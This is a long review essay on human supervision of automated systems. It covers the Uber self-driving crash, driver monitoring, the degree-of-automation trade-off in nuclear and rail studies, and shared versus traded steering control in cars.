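On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber was developing to drive itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A human operator sat behind the wheel to monitor the car and step in. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and an inward-facing camera:

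| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | The car detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 1.5 seconds | The software kept changing its classification, between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and discarded her earlier movements each time |
| 1.2 seconds | The software recognised that a collision was imminent and began a deliberate one-second delay |
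| About 1 second | The operator looked back at the road |
| 0.2 seconds | The car sounded an alert and began to slow down |
| 0.02 seconds | The operator took the steering wheel |

The operator put a hand on the wheel about two-tenths of a second after the alert but braked only after the impact. Many experiments count a hand on the wheel as a takeover, and by that measure this one was very fast.

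The car was travelling at about 71 kilometres per hour, or 19.7 metres per second. At that speed, a hard stop takes about 28 metres, a distance the car would cover in 1.4 seconds without braking. An attentive driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react must therefore see the danger at least 2.9 seconds ahead. If the car had sounded an alert when it first detected something in the road, the operator would have had 2.7 seconds to look up and understand. One second before impact, even instant full braking could not have stopped the car in time.

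Uber had designed the delay to keep the car from braking violently for false alarms. The company had also disabled the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving, and had cut the crew from two operators to one a few months before. The design therefore relied on a single operator to handle any emergency during that second, without alerting the operator to it.

The operator had been streaming a television programme on a phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. The Board named this failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for poor oversight of its operators and for doing too little about complacency. The crash shows that a camera inside the car achieves little when nobody checks the recording until afterwards,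 but it is not evidence about what a conscientious operator can do.

### Watching the driver, warning earlier and practising by hand

A driver monitoring system checks drivers and warns them when their attention lapses. The simpler kind measures small turning forces on the steering wheel, which don't show where the driver is looking. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group, followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with such a system for a month. They received nearly 4,000 attention warnings, about half of them when they already had at least one hand on the wheel. The more urgent follow-up warnings became much rarer after the first week, as drivers learned to respond to the initial warning in time.

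An eye-tracking camera is a better check and could have detected the long glances in Tempe, but it doesn't show whether the driver expects to act. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues reported test-track experiments in which 76 people supervised a car that drove almost perfectly for half an hour and then failed to avoid a stationary car or a large bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 drivers (28%) still hit the object while looking at it. Many had apparently assumed that the car would deal with it.

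Driver monitoring is therefore worth having because it removes the worst inattention, but designers should not assume that a driver who looks attentive will be able to take over in time.

Earlier alerts give people more time to take over. At motorway speed, a car travels 30 metres in each extra second. Even a simple warning can help a person notice a failure that is easy to miss. In a 1968 simulator study that Gawron describes, pilots missed 39 of 216 failures in which the autopilot stopped working, but only 5 of 216 in which it steered the aircraft off course. They missed fewer failures when the cockpit had a caution light.

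Earlier alerts are also less certain, so more of them will be false. In an experiment with 39 maritime students, also in Gawron's review, false alarms made the students check the automated systems more often but slowed them down in solving real problems. Uber's delay was meant to avoid the same kind of false alarm, but it used up the time the operator needed. Alerts also cover only the faults that the machine detects. The cars in Victor's experiments gave no warning of the obstacle.

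The cursor experiment supports manual practice, because controlling first made people better monitors. So does the earlier finding that ten minutes of manual work restored people's detection of failures. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator if that is impossible. Some operators evidently want to control by hand, since Bainbridge reports that managers at one automated plant had to be present at night to keep the crew from switching the process to manual.

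In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand flying had held up fairly well despite years of automation. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Practising only hand flying would miss the skills that had faded most.

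None of these remedies helps when a failure leaves the operator only a second or two to respond. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to such failures, whatever it cost. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

### What field data would settle

Whether a monitored car is safe enough depends on two numbers:

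crashes per kilometre = failures per kilometre × share of failures that the driver does not correct in time.

Suppose the automation makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 kilometres and drivers miss 1% of them, causing one crash per million kilometres. If engineers make the automation ten times more reliable but drivers come to miss 10% of its mistakes, the crash rate stays the same. Laboratory experiments can't show how the share of mistakes drivers miss changes when failures are months apart.

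Crash reports cannot show how often drivers fail as monitors either, because they leave out the automation failures that drivers corrected. In 2024, the US road safety regulator finished an investigation that included 467 crashes of Teslas using Autopilot. In 211 of them, the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to respond to, which shows that drivers sometimes fail as monitors.

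Carmakers could measure how often drivers take over in time by recording every occasion when the automation would have caused a crash without the driver. For each one, they would need to know when the hazard became visible, when the driver looked at it, when the driver acted and when the car was under steady control again. If drivers handled 300 such failures without a miss, the carmaker could be about 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1%. Observing 300 failures would take three million kilometres of driving if one occurred every 10,000 kilometres, and 30 million if one occurred every 100,000. Researchers would also have to separate new users from those with a year's experience, and compare each group's results with the same drivers' manual driving on similar roads.

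## Does more automation make failures harder to handle?

Most of the monitoring experiments compared people who had automation with people who did not. Designers more often choose between less automation and more, such as an aid that only diagnoses a fault and one that also selects the repair. According to the lumberjack hypothesis, the second aid will make routine work better and easier, but people will cope worse when it fails. The psychologist Christopher Wickens chose the name because taller trees fall harder.

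In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues give the example of software that helps surgeons find their way during an operation. The lumberjack hypothesis predicts that surgeons will be faster and more accurate with a more automated version while it works, but that its errors will do more harm. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which ranks a machine by the stage of work it takes over, from gathering information to carrying out an action, and by how much of that stage it does. If the hypothesis holds, designers cannot judge an aid just by how well it performs when it is working correctly.

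### What 18 experiments found

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They had no common scale for such different systems, so they ranked the conditions within each experiment, with manual work at 0. An aid ranked higher than another if it did more at the same stage, covered a later stage, or both. This method cannot rank an aid that does a lot at an early stage against one that does a little at a late stage, but none of the 18 experiments made that comparison.

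Onnasch and colleagues then ranked the results, treating two conditions as tied unless they differed significantly. They compared this ranking with the ranking by degree of automation using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every step up in automation goes with a higher result, −1 if every step goes with a lower one, and 0 if there is no overall trend. Suppose an experiment tests three increasingly automated aids, and people recover equally well from failures of the first two but significantly worse from failures of the third. Of the three pairs, two show a decline and one is tied, so tau is −2 ÷ √(3 × 2), or −0.816.

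These were the averages across experiments:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance by hand after it broke down | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 |

The benefit during routine operation is the best supported of these. Only nine experiments measured people's performance after a breakdown. The correlation was negative in five, at or near zero in three, and positive (0.333) in one.

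The statistical test was also lenient. Onnasch and colleagues printed critical values for a one-sided test at the 10% level, while most researchers use 5%. The result for breakdowns is also significant in a one-sided test at 5% (p = 0.03), but a two-sided test, which allows for the possibility that more automation helps people recover, gives a p-value of about 0.06. The result for awareness is almost exactly at the one-sided 5% threshold, and the result for workload is not significant even at 10%.

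Ranking also discards the size of an effect, so a delay of half a second counts as much as a delay of ten minutes. Small experiments often miss real differences, which this method records as ties. The true trend could therefore be stronger or weaker than the trend in the averages.

Onnasch and colleagues reported that the trade-off was much sharper when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was 0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. They suggested that people who choose actions themselves stay aware enough to carry on without the automation. This is plausible, but their table of results shows that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, with correlations of −0.816 and −1. Designers have good reason to be careful about automating the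 selection of actions, but two experiments are too few to establish that the trade-off is sharper there.

Some researchers had hoped that a medium degree of automation would avoid the trade-off. In Endsley and Kiris's route-choosing experiment, people with medium automation stayed more aware of the situation than people with full automation. Onnasch and colleagues doubted that a medium degree was safe, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk. They advised designers to keep people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from a failure matters.

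In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber compared many ways of dividing a dynamic control task between a person and a computer. While the automation worked, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions. But they recovered worse from a failure if they had not been carrying out actions themselves. Their awareness of the situation was better when the computer selected the option. The experiment's near-zero correlation of 0.025 for performance after a breakdown in the 2014 analysis is an average, so it doesn't show that the effect depended on which part of the task the computer did.

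Also, most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else. Only one of those four, a study of air traffic controllers, measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no effect of the degree of automation.

### Nuclear crews and a stuck valve

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning therefore looked for the trade-off among professionals. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports their experiment with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the behaviour of an entire nuclear plant. Eight crews of three worked through operating procedures with a computerised procedure system. Each crew worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing degrees of automation.

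Every scenario had the same three phases:

1. For about 30 minutes, the crew tested the pressure relief system by opening and closing 16 pilot valves. One failed and left a relief valve stuck open. The crew was supposed to close a separate block valve behind it.
2. A disturbance, such as a leak in the turbine hall, brought the relief system into use. The crew had to close the block valve quickly to prevent a loss of coolant and a rapid drop in temperature.
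3. The reactor shut down automatically, which opened the faulty relief valve again.

The fault and the disturbance varied between scenarios, and the experimenters assigned the scenarios to the four conditions at random. The results did not fit the hypothesis well:

| Measure | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|
| Response time and task performance | No significant difference |
| Workload | No significant difference |
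| Situation awareness | Higher |
| Operators' ratings of working with the automation | Worse |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems | Worse |

The experimenters measured awareness by asking operators after each scenario how important various process parameters had been and comparing their answers with experts' answers. The overall difference between the four conditions was borderline (p = 0.05), but the evidence for a steady upward trend was stronger (p = 0.01).

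Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, also describe an earlier experiment in a French nuclear simulator. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient and had no significant effect on awareness, workload or performance during failures. Designers would hope for this result, but it is weak evidence about real crews because most of the participants were engineers rather than licensed operators, they worked alone, and they did not have to use the procedure system.

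### The dispute over the nuclear study

Wickens and colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test. Their most basic objection was that a valve failed but the procedure system did not, so the study did not show what happens when the automation itself fails. They also raised four objections to the measurements. In a 2024 commentary, Endsley accepted the valve as a realistic failure but agreed with the other four objections.

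One of these was that eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in performance, so a non-significant result does not show that there is none. In their reply, *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by the original conclusions. They had added data from two more scenarios and again found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). They put the statistical power of this larger analysis at 94%, so it would probably have detected an effect of the size they assumed. It could still have missed a smaller effect, and a small increase in mishandled failures can have serious consequences in a nuclear plant.

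The psychologist Shayne Loft suggested using Bayesian statistics, which can measure how strongly the data favour "no effect" over a specified effect. Jamieson and Skraaning were wary because the result can depend on what the researcher believed beforehand.

The awareness measure has a more serious weakness, because an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Endsley added that operators answered after the scenario, when they might already have worked out what had gone wrong. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the stuck valve had challenged the crews throughout, so operators were drawing on knowledge they had kept up to date. They also noted that nobody has a well-validated awareness measure for process control, and that the 2014 analysis had itself counted some operator errors as signs of lost awareness. These replies support the measure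 as a reasonable compromise, but they do not show that operators with more automation knew more about the plant when they had to act.

The operators' own ratings favour the lumberjack hypothesis, since more automation made them feel less able to work with the system and more out of the loop. Wickens and colleagues thought these ratings deserved more weight in the study. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that the operators may simply have disliked the new automation or been unused to it. Either explanation is possible, since people can feel out of the loop and still perform well, at least for one session.

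Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the study did not measure routine performance. It therefore cannot test the whole trade-off, but this omission does not affect its finding about failures, the part of the trade-off that worries designers most.

Endsley also objected that the crews would have expected another stuck valve after the first, and that operators with nothing else to do are less likely to lose track of the automation. Jamieson and Skraaning answered that they had randomised the order of the conditions and that the crews had plenty of other work, because each disturbance created new problems. They added that crews did not simply learn the solution, since some closed the block valve late and others never found it. Randomising the order stops practice from favouring one condition, but the fourth stuck valve would still be less surprising than the first.

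Endsley argued more broadly that the hypothesis concerns probabilities, so a few studies that don't find the effect do not refute it. But unless its proponents specify how large the increase in probability is, no experiment could count against it. Endsley also classified 26 aircraft accidents and incidents from Gawron's review and found that 58% involved people who had lost awareness or were out of the loop. These cases show that the problem occurs among professionals, but not that it becomes more common with more automation, because the list has no comparison group of similar flights with less automation.

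Jamieson and Skraaning also question whether anyone can measure the degree of automation in a real plant. For a 1998 simulator experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six scenarios by how automated they were. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classification from records of which automatic devices had been active and for how long. They could justify almost any classification, depending on the formula they used. Some airlines had similar trouble with policies based on a simple hierarchy of automation levels. Pilots can combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in many ways, so the airlines dropped the hierarchy and let pilots choose a suitable combination. This measurement problem and the Defense Science Board's objection to a single number both matter less to a designer comparing two versions of one aid, as Jamieson and Skraaning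 did with the procedure system.

### What counts as an automation failure

The argument about the valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to write *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). They argue that researchers have defined automation failure either too narrowly or too broadly to test predictions about how people respond. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, sets out the categories they propose:

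- **Elementary failures** are faults in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power.
- **Systemic failures** arise from the way automation fits into the larger system. A faulty sensor may mislead it, two automatic systems may work against each other, or a controller may hide a broken component.
- **Interaction breakdowns** happen when the design defeats the people using it, for example by entering a hidden mode or blocking an action they need to take.

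They list human and organisational mistakes, such as poor training, separately. The 737 MAX crashes show why the narrow definition is inadequate. MCAS responded to the sensor reading it received as Boeing had designed it to, so a definition limited to elementary failures would not count this as an automation failure.

The stuck valve is relevant under Skraaning and Jamieson's definition. The procedure system signalled the relief valves to close, one stayed open, and the system could not go on to its next step. The crew had to deal with the problem even though the software was sound. But Wickens and colleagues are right that this differs from a procedure system that gives wrong instructions, because the crew then has to notice the error and do without the system's help. More automation may help a crew manage a broken valve while the procedure system works, and the nuclear study is evidence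 only about that situation.

The 2014 analysis also defines failure narrowly, counting only complete breakdowns after which people had to do the task by hand. To support the trade-off, Onnasch and colleagues cite an experiment by Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder in which airline pilots used an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. The aid sometimes gave wrong advice but did not break down, so the experiment is not included in the average of −0.337. That average therefore leaves out some of the best evidence from professionals that more automation can make errors worse.

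Researchers have rarely studied systemic failures. In 2024, Kanaan and Donmez applied the new categories to experiments on automated driving and found only two that had used a systemic failure. Most of the experiments had tested similar takeovers.

*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that specialists in human performance should focus on how the interface shows what the automation is doing, both when it fails and when it works as designed. This is sensible advice for display design, because a crew can respond only to what it can see. Experimenters still have to specify the kind of failure, because people notice a blank screen much more easily than a plausible but wrong instruction.

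### Railway signallers during a disruption

In *Impact of Automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested three degrees of automation, all in everyday use on British railways. Six signallers, each with at least five years' experience at a London signal box, worked in a training simulator. In the manual condition, they set every train's route. In the medium condition, the computer sent trains along fixed paths until the signaller cancelled them. In the high condition, the computer used the timetable to set routes and resolve conflicts between trains.

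Each run lasted 30 minutes. Halfway through, the experimenters closed a platform at a busy station, and the signallers had to route trains around it. They rated their workload every two minutes on a nine-point scale, and the simulator scored the whole run against the timetable:

| Automation | Workload before the closure | Workload after it | Performance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 4.40 | 5.52 | 75% |
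| Medium | 3.31 | 4.37 | 82% |
| High | 1.77 | 3.69 | 85% |

More automation reduced workload in both halves. Performance was significantly better with medium or high automation than with none, but the difference between medium and high was not significant. Balfe and colleagues therefore suggest that medium automation may bring much of the benefit with less cost and complexity.

Workload rose most steeply under high automation during the disruption. The signallers had been watching much of the time and suddenly had to get involved. The automation also created extra work, because they had to place electronic reminders on the signals to stop the computer from sending trains to the closed platform. Even so, their workload stayed lower than in the other conditions.

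These results favour automation but provide little evidence for or against the lumberjack hypothesis. The route-setting software could not reliably handle the closure, but it did not break down. The single performance score also combines the normal and disrupted halves, so good routine work could hide a poor response to the closure. Balfe and colleagues did not measure awareness because they had no validated measure of it for signalling.

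### When more automation is worth it

Whether the trade-off exists can change a designer's decision. Suppose a more automated aid saves *S* each time it works, compared with a simpler aid, and costs an extra *C* each time it fails. If it fails with probability *p*, it is worth having on average when

(1 − *p*) × *S* > *p* × *C*,

which is the same as

*p* < *S* ÷ (*S* + *C*).

If the aid saves 1 unit each time it works and loses an extra 1,000 each time it fails, it is better than the simpler aid only if it fails less than once in 1,001 uses. If it fails once in 2,000 uses, it saves 1,999 units and loses 1,000, a net gain of 999. If it fails once in 500, it saves 499 and loses 1,000, so the simpler aid is better.

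*C* is how much more a failure costs with the more automated aid than with the simpler one. If a failure costs 10,000 units with either aid, *C* is zero. If crews mishandle 10% of failures with the simpler aid and 15% with the more automated one, and each mishandled failure costs 20,000 units, *C* is 5% of 20,000, or 1,000 units.

The answer changes greatly as the trade-off weakens:

| Extra cost of a failure | More automation pays if it fails less than |
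|---|---|
| 1,000 | Once in 1,001 uses |
| 100 | Once in 101 uses |
| 10 | Once in 11 uses |
| 0 | Every time |

If there is no trade-off, as Jamieson and Skraaning's results suggest for their procedure system, even an aid that fails once in 500 uses is worth having. If the better awareness measured in their study also helps crews handle failures, *C* is negative and the case for the aid is stronger. But finding no significant difference in an experiment does not justify setting *C* to zero, so it is safer to repeat the calculation with the largest value of *C* that the evidence allows.

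The formula also assumes that both aids fail equally often. A more automated aid usually has more software and sensors, so it may fail more often, and the designer must then count the full harm from each additional failure. If a single failure could kill many people, an aid that performs well on average may still be unacceptable.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

A decisive experiment would use licensed crews and two versions of one aid that differ only in whether the aid selects the action, since the 2014 analysis suggests the danger lies there. It would measure performance on the same task before and after a failure, while the crews also did their other usual work. For half the crews, a plant component would fail while the aid kept working, and for the other half, the aid itself would give a wrong instruction. The results would show whether the two sides disagree about how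 people respond to failures or only about what counts as a failure.

Each crew should face just one failure, after a long period without any, because a crew can be surprised only once. Each crew could therefore test only one version of the aid, and the experiment would need far more crews than the eight in the nuclear study. The experimenters would also have to measure what operators knew when the failure occurred, but stopping the simulator to ask them could give the failure away. Researchers at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway have used eye tracking to see whether operators were looking at the important displays. The results agreed moderately well with those from direct questions, but scoring the recordings by hand took too long.

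The newer Halden experiments that Skraaning describes test individual operators on systemic failures in a simulated small reactor, to find ways to support them. The experiments should help with part of the problem, but they are unlikely to settle the dispute because their stated purpose does not include comparing degrees of automation.

The number of crews needed depends on the smallest effect that matters. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mishandled failures from 10% to 40%, the experimenters would need about 30 crews for each aid and each kind of failure, or 120 in all. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% would take about 680 crews in each group, which is more than any one laboratory could recruit. Plant operators could get closer by building the same test into their crews' regular simulator training and pooling the results. If 120 crews showed no difference, designers could reasonably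 rule out a very large rise in mishandled failures from more automation, but not the rise of five percentage points that produced the extra cost of 1,000 units in the calculation above.

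## Does shared control work better than handing control back and forth?

How much a machine does is only part of the design. Two cars with the same steering computer can give their drivers different jobs, depending on whether driver and computer hand control back and forth or share it. Researchers have often measured how quickly drivers take over, but have rarely compared the two arrangements directly.

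De Winter and colleagues present the disagreement as a debate they had held in front of students for about ten years. David Abbink argues for sharing control, Joost de Winter argues for trading it, and Sebastiaan Petermeijer looks for a resolution.

### Six pitfalls of automation

The debate starts from six problems that traded control can cause. Earlier sections covered three of them: lost awareness, deskilling and a workload that swings between boredom and panic. The other three concern how people use the automation. Behavioural adaptation is taking more risk because of a safety feature, as when crews sailed faster once their ships had radar. Misuse is relying on automation more than its performance justifies, and disuse is refusing automation that would help.

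| Pitfall | Abbink, for sharing | De Winter, for trading |
|---|---|---|
| Lost awareness | Drivers can feel what the automation is doing | The forces may be too faint to show whether the system is on |
| Deskilling | Drivers keep steering, so they keep practising | Guidance can hinder learning, and moving between guided and unguided driving may make this worse |
| Unbalanced workload | Drivers always have something to do | Systems on sale need lights and warnings to keep hands on the wheel, which adds work |
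| Behavioural adaptation | It still happens, but designers can counter it | Drivers speed up when steering gets easier |
| Misuse | Drivers learn the system's limits by feel | Serious crashes are rare and usually have other causes as well |
| Disuse | Drivers can correct the automation without switching it off | A wheel that pushes back is annoying, so drivers may switch it off |

Abbink blames these problems on the decision to trade control, not on automation itself. Abbink argues that trading control works in airliners because pilots, unlike drivers, are selected and trained, work in pairs and usually have more time to respond.

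De Winter replies that when people stay in the loop, their mistakes still affect the system, and that sharing control improves routine driving very little. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road averaged 7.4 centimetres from the lane centre with shared steering and 8.7 without it. A computer can follow a lane better than that by itself. But the main purpose of sharing is to let drivers catch the automation's errors, so its effect when something fails matters more than its effect on routine driving.

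Both debaters discuss a 2008 experiment by Frank Flemisch and colleagues, in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing the steering stayed on the road, while everyone who had left the steering to the automation drove off the road. De Winter objects that a complete failure at the worst possible moment is rare. That is a fair reason not to estimate crash rates from the experiment, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two groups.

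Petermeijer finds gaps in the arguments on both sides. There is little evidence that drivers who keep their hands on the wheel also pay attention to the road. The fact that people usually blame crashes on human error also doesn't show that automation would do better, because the law holds drivers responsible as long as the car works as designed.

In 2022, Abbink thought driverless cars were a long way from being common, but Waymo now runs a large fleet of them. However, Abbink's case for sharing control applies only while drivers are responsible for the automation's failures. Once a company accepts that responsibility, Abbink also prefers trading control. The disagreement is therefore mainly about cars at SAE level 2.

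### Eleven drivers and some hidden obstacles

A fair comparison has to include the driver's failures as well as the computer's. In *Who's the Boss?*, Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020) had 11 people steer a simulated vehicle along a winding road at 36 kilometres per hour. Each run had ten obstacles, which came into view about four seconds ahead. The experimenters hid two obstacles from the driver and another two from the computer, and told the drivers beforehand that they would.

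They compared five arrangements. In manual control the driver steered alone, and in automatic control the computer did. With the autopilot, the computer steered until the driver pressed a button to take over. With active safety, the driver steered until the computer expected a collision and took over. With the haptic wheel, both steered throughout. Each person drove three runs in every arrangement except the fully automatic one. These are the obstacles they hit:

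| Arrangement | No fault | Hidden from the driver | Hidden from the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0 of 264 | 66 of 66 | Does not apply |
| Automatic | 0 of 24 | Does not apply | 6 of 6 |
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 |
| Active safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 |
| Haptic wheel | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 |

Having both a driver and a computer prevented most of the collisions that either would have had alone. The haptic wheel had the fewest collisions overall, with six, compared with ten for the autopilot. That difference is only four collisions, and it comes entirely from obstacles that both the driver and the computer could see. When one of them could not see an obstacle, the two arrangements had five collisions out of 132 each.

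The three joint arrangements did not differ significantly in hits overall (p = 0.40). The clear exception was active safety when the driver could not see the obstacle. Drivers often refused to let the computer turn the wheel because they saw no reason to swerve. Changing whether the driver or the computer starts the takeover therefore changes whose mistakes are hardest to correct.

The nine hits without any fault suggest that sharing control can add errors, because neither the drivers nor the computer hit such obstacles when working alone. If the haptic wheel's rates were exact and the computer never missed anything, sharing would reduce collisions only for drivers who overlook more than about one obstacle in 190. For more careful drivers, it would add more collisions than it prevented. That figure is only an illustration because it rests on a single no-fault hit, but it shows why the benefit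 of sharing depends on how often people and machines fail.

Drivers with the haptic wheel also began to swerve slightly earlier, 11.3 metres before the obstacle compared with 10.4 metres for drivers with the autopilot. At that speed, the difference is less than a tenth of a second. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that people who expect a fault at one obstacle in five may respond very differently from people who rarely encounter faults.

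### Meaningful human control

Avoiding a collision is not the only reason to keep a driver involved. If the law blames drivers for crashes, they should also have a real chance to prevent them. Meaningful human control is the principle that people should keep control of automated systems and responsibility for what they do. The system has to respond to the relevant people's reasons, and it must be possible to trace its behaviour to someone responsible. Luciano Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues turned this into four properties:

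1. The system has a clearly defined domain in which it may operate, including moral limits, and has ways of staying within it.
2. People and machine have compatible pictures of each other, their surroundings and that domain.
3. People have enough ability and authority to control the outcome.
4. Each action links to at least one person who is aware of being responsible for it.

George and colleagues used these properties to compare haptic shared and traded control with 24 drivers in a virtual-reality simulator. The car kept to 50 kilometres per hour while overtaking slower traffic on a two-way road. In each of eight automated runs, the computer steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash. In the traded version, a small push on the wheel gave the driver full control, and the computer took it back one second after the driver stopped pushing.

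After every run, drivers rated from 1 to 10 how far they agreed with statements about the car. Three statements covered the second property ("the car understood me", "I understood the car" and "we were working together"), one covered control, and one covered responsibility. George and colleagues also recorded what drivers did, including how fast they responded, how hard they steered and how close they came to the motorcyclist. The researchers did not test the first property, because both versions had the same operating domain.

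When sharing control, drivers responded sooner, needed less force and kept a larger time margin before a collision than when control was handed back and forth. The margin is the most convincing of these results, because the researchers had to define the start of a response differently in the two versions, which makes response times harder to compare. Drivers also seemed to feel more in control and to understand the car better when sharing, but these comparisons of ratings were exploratory and were not corrected for the number of tests.

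Drivers' ratings did not match their behaviour well. George and colleagues predicted 15 links between the two and confirmed only the one mentioned earlier, between conflicting forces and feeling less understood. One other link was significant but in the opposite direction to the prediction: drivers who responded later felt more in control. A late correction has to be larger, so it may feel more like control than a small, early one. If so, a designer who relied on drivers' ratings could prefer a car that leaves corrections too late.

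The drivers' sense of being understood was also partly an illusion, because the computer followed a recorded path and could not adapt to anyone. Drivers felt highly responsible in both versions, perhaps because the experimenters had told them they would need to intervene. The fourth property can therefore seem satisfied without the third if drivers accept responsibility for failures that the design makes hard to prevent.

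These results are preliminary. Most of the drivers were students or researchers, each drove the automated car for less than 15 minutes, and the traded-control version lacked the warnings that a real car might give. The computer was also always at fault, so the experiment does not show how shared control works when the driver is wrong.

### Returning control gradually

Designers can also combine the two forms by letting the computer drive alone and then keeping some guidance on the wheel after the driver takes over. This might reduce the unsteady steering that often follows a takeover. Van Dintel (2019), in *Highly Automated Driving*, tested the idea with 30 drivers in a moving simulator. They played a game on a touchscreen while the car drove itself along a motorway at 100 kilometres per hour. A stationary vehicle then appeared ahead, and the car warned them either five or seven seconds before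 they would reach it.

Each driver made ten takeovers with an immediate return to manual steering and ten with continued guidance, for a total of 600 takeovers. Guidance made their paths more consistent and their swerves gentler, and they moved clear of the vehicle's path sooner. But they passed closer to the vehicle, and forces on the wheel conflicted more when they had only five seconds to respond.

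The likely cause was that the computer planned every lane change to last four seconds, even when drivers had less time. With five seconds' warning, drivers took about two seconds to respond, leaving only three. The guidance was still steering gently towards the next lane when the car reached the obstacle, so drivers who wanted to swerve more sharply had to push against it. With seven seconds' warning, they had about 4.3 seconds left, just enough for the planned manoeuvre. Guidance after a takeover should therefore adapt to the time available.

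Drivers failed to respond in time in four takeovers with immediate return and one with guidance. The two systems behaved identically until the driver responded, so this difference is not evidence for guidance. A software error shortened the warning from seven seconds to five in 45 takeovers with immediate return. Van Dintel moved these to the five-second group, which made the comparison less balanced.

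In this experiment, the guidance stayed on until the driver switched it off. Ryo Kondo and colleagues tried returning control more gradually, by fading the guidance once the driver began to steer. Drivers kept the car steadier this way than when the automation switched off at the warning. But fading was not significantly better than letting the automation steer until the driver took over and then switching it off at once. Some of the benefit may therefore come from not leaving the car with nobody steering.

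### When driver and computer want different paths

Conflict is hard to avoid because no computer can always predict what a driver intends. The computer may start to overtake when the driver wants to stay in lane. In traded control, the driver ends the conflict by taking over but loses the computer's help, while in shared control the driver keeps the help but has to push against the computer.

Petermeijer and colleagues compared shared and traded control on a test track in 2022, using the same steering program for both. The program steered the car uncomfortably close to a parked car. With traded control, drivers switched the automation off by taking over, while with shared control they felt the wheel resist as they corrected the path. Drivers preferred shared control in these conditions, so a wheel that resists is not always more annoying than automation that switches off.

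De Winter's best evidence for trading comes from emergencies in which the computer is right and the driver is slow or mistaken. In another simulator study by Bhardwaj and others, the computer had to steer around a pedestrian. The traded version disconnected the steering wheel, so the driver could not interfere. De Winter supposes that the computer steers correctly in 99% of emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%, and uses the study's results to estimate the collisions in 1,000 emergencies:

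| Who steers | Expected collisions |
|---|---|
| Computer alone | 10 |
| Driver with strong guidance | 55 |
| Driver with weak guidance | 228 |

This calculation counts only real emergencies. A computer that can disconnect the wheel might also do so on a false alarm, while the driver is steering safely. Its advantage over strong guidance would disappear if false alarms caused 45 extra collisions for every 1,000 real emergencies. Designers therefore need to know how often the computer raises false alarms, as well as how well it handles real emergencies.

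Abbink would leave systems such as emergency braking out of the debate because they act so late, often less than a second before impact, that a driver could not do the job and is unlikely to rely on them. De Winter replies that this excludes the best example of trading control by definition. The dispute matters little to a designer, who can give a car shared steering for ordinary driving and automatic braking for emergencies. Combining shared steering with automatic steering is harder, because the driver already has both hands on the wheel and may resist, as happened in Michigan.

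### What happens when the guidance stops

People who get used to a guiding force may keep steering as if it were still there after it stops, which researchers call an after-effect. In one simulator experiment, 32 people drove at 100 kilometres per hour with several kinds of guidance, which shut off each time 41 metres, or about a second and a half, before a bend. Drivers showed brief after-effects following continuous guidance, but none following guidance that acted only when the car was about to stray more than half a metre from the lane centre.

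Continuous guidance still has advantages over occasional guidance. Both prevented large errors, but continuous guidance kept the car closer to the centre, and drivers found it more satisfying than the basic half-metre version. A designer has to weigh these advantages against the chance that the guidance will stop without warning.

Trading control can also leave after-effects. On a test track, drivers who had been using automation drove slightly faster after switching it off for road works than drivers who had steered throughout. None of them crashed, and the effects were smaller than in earlier simulator experiments.

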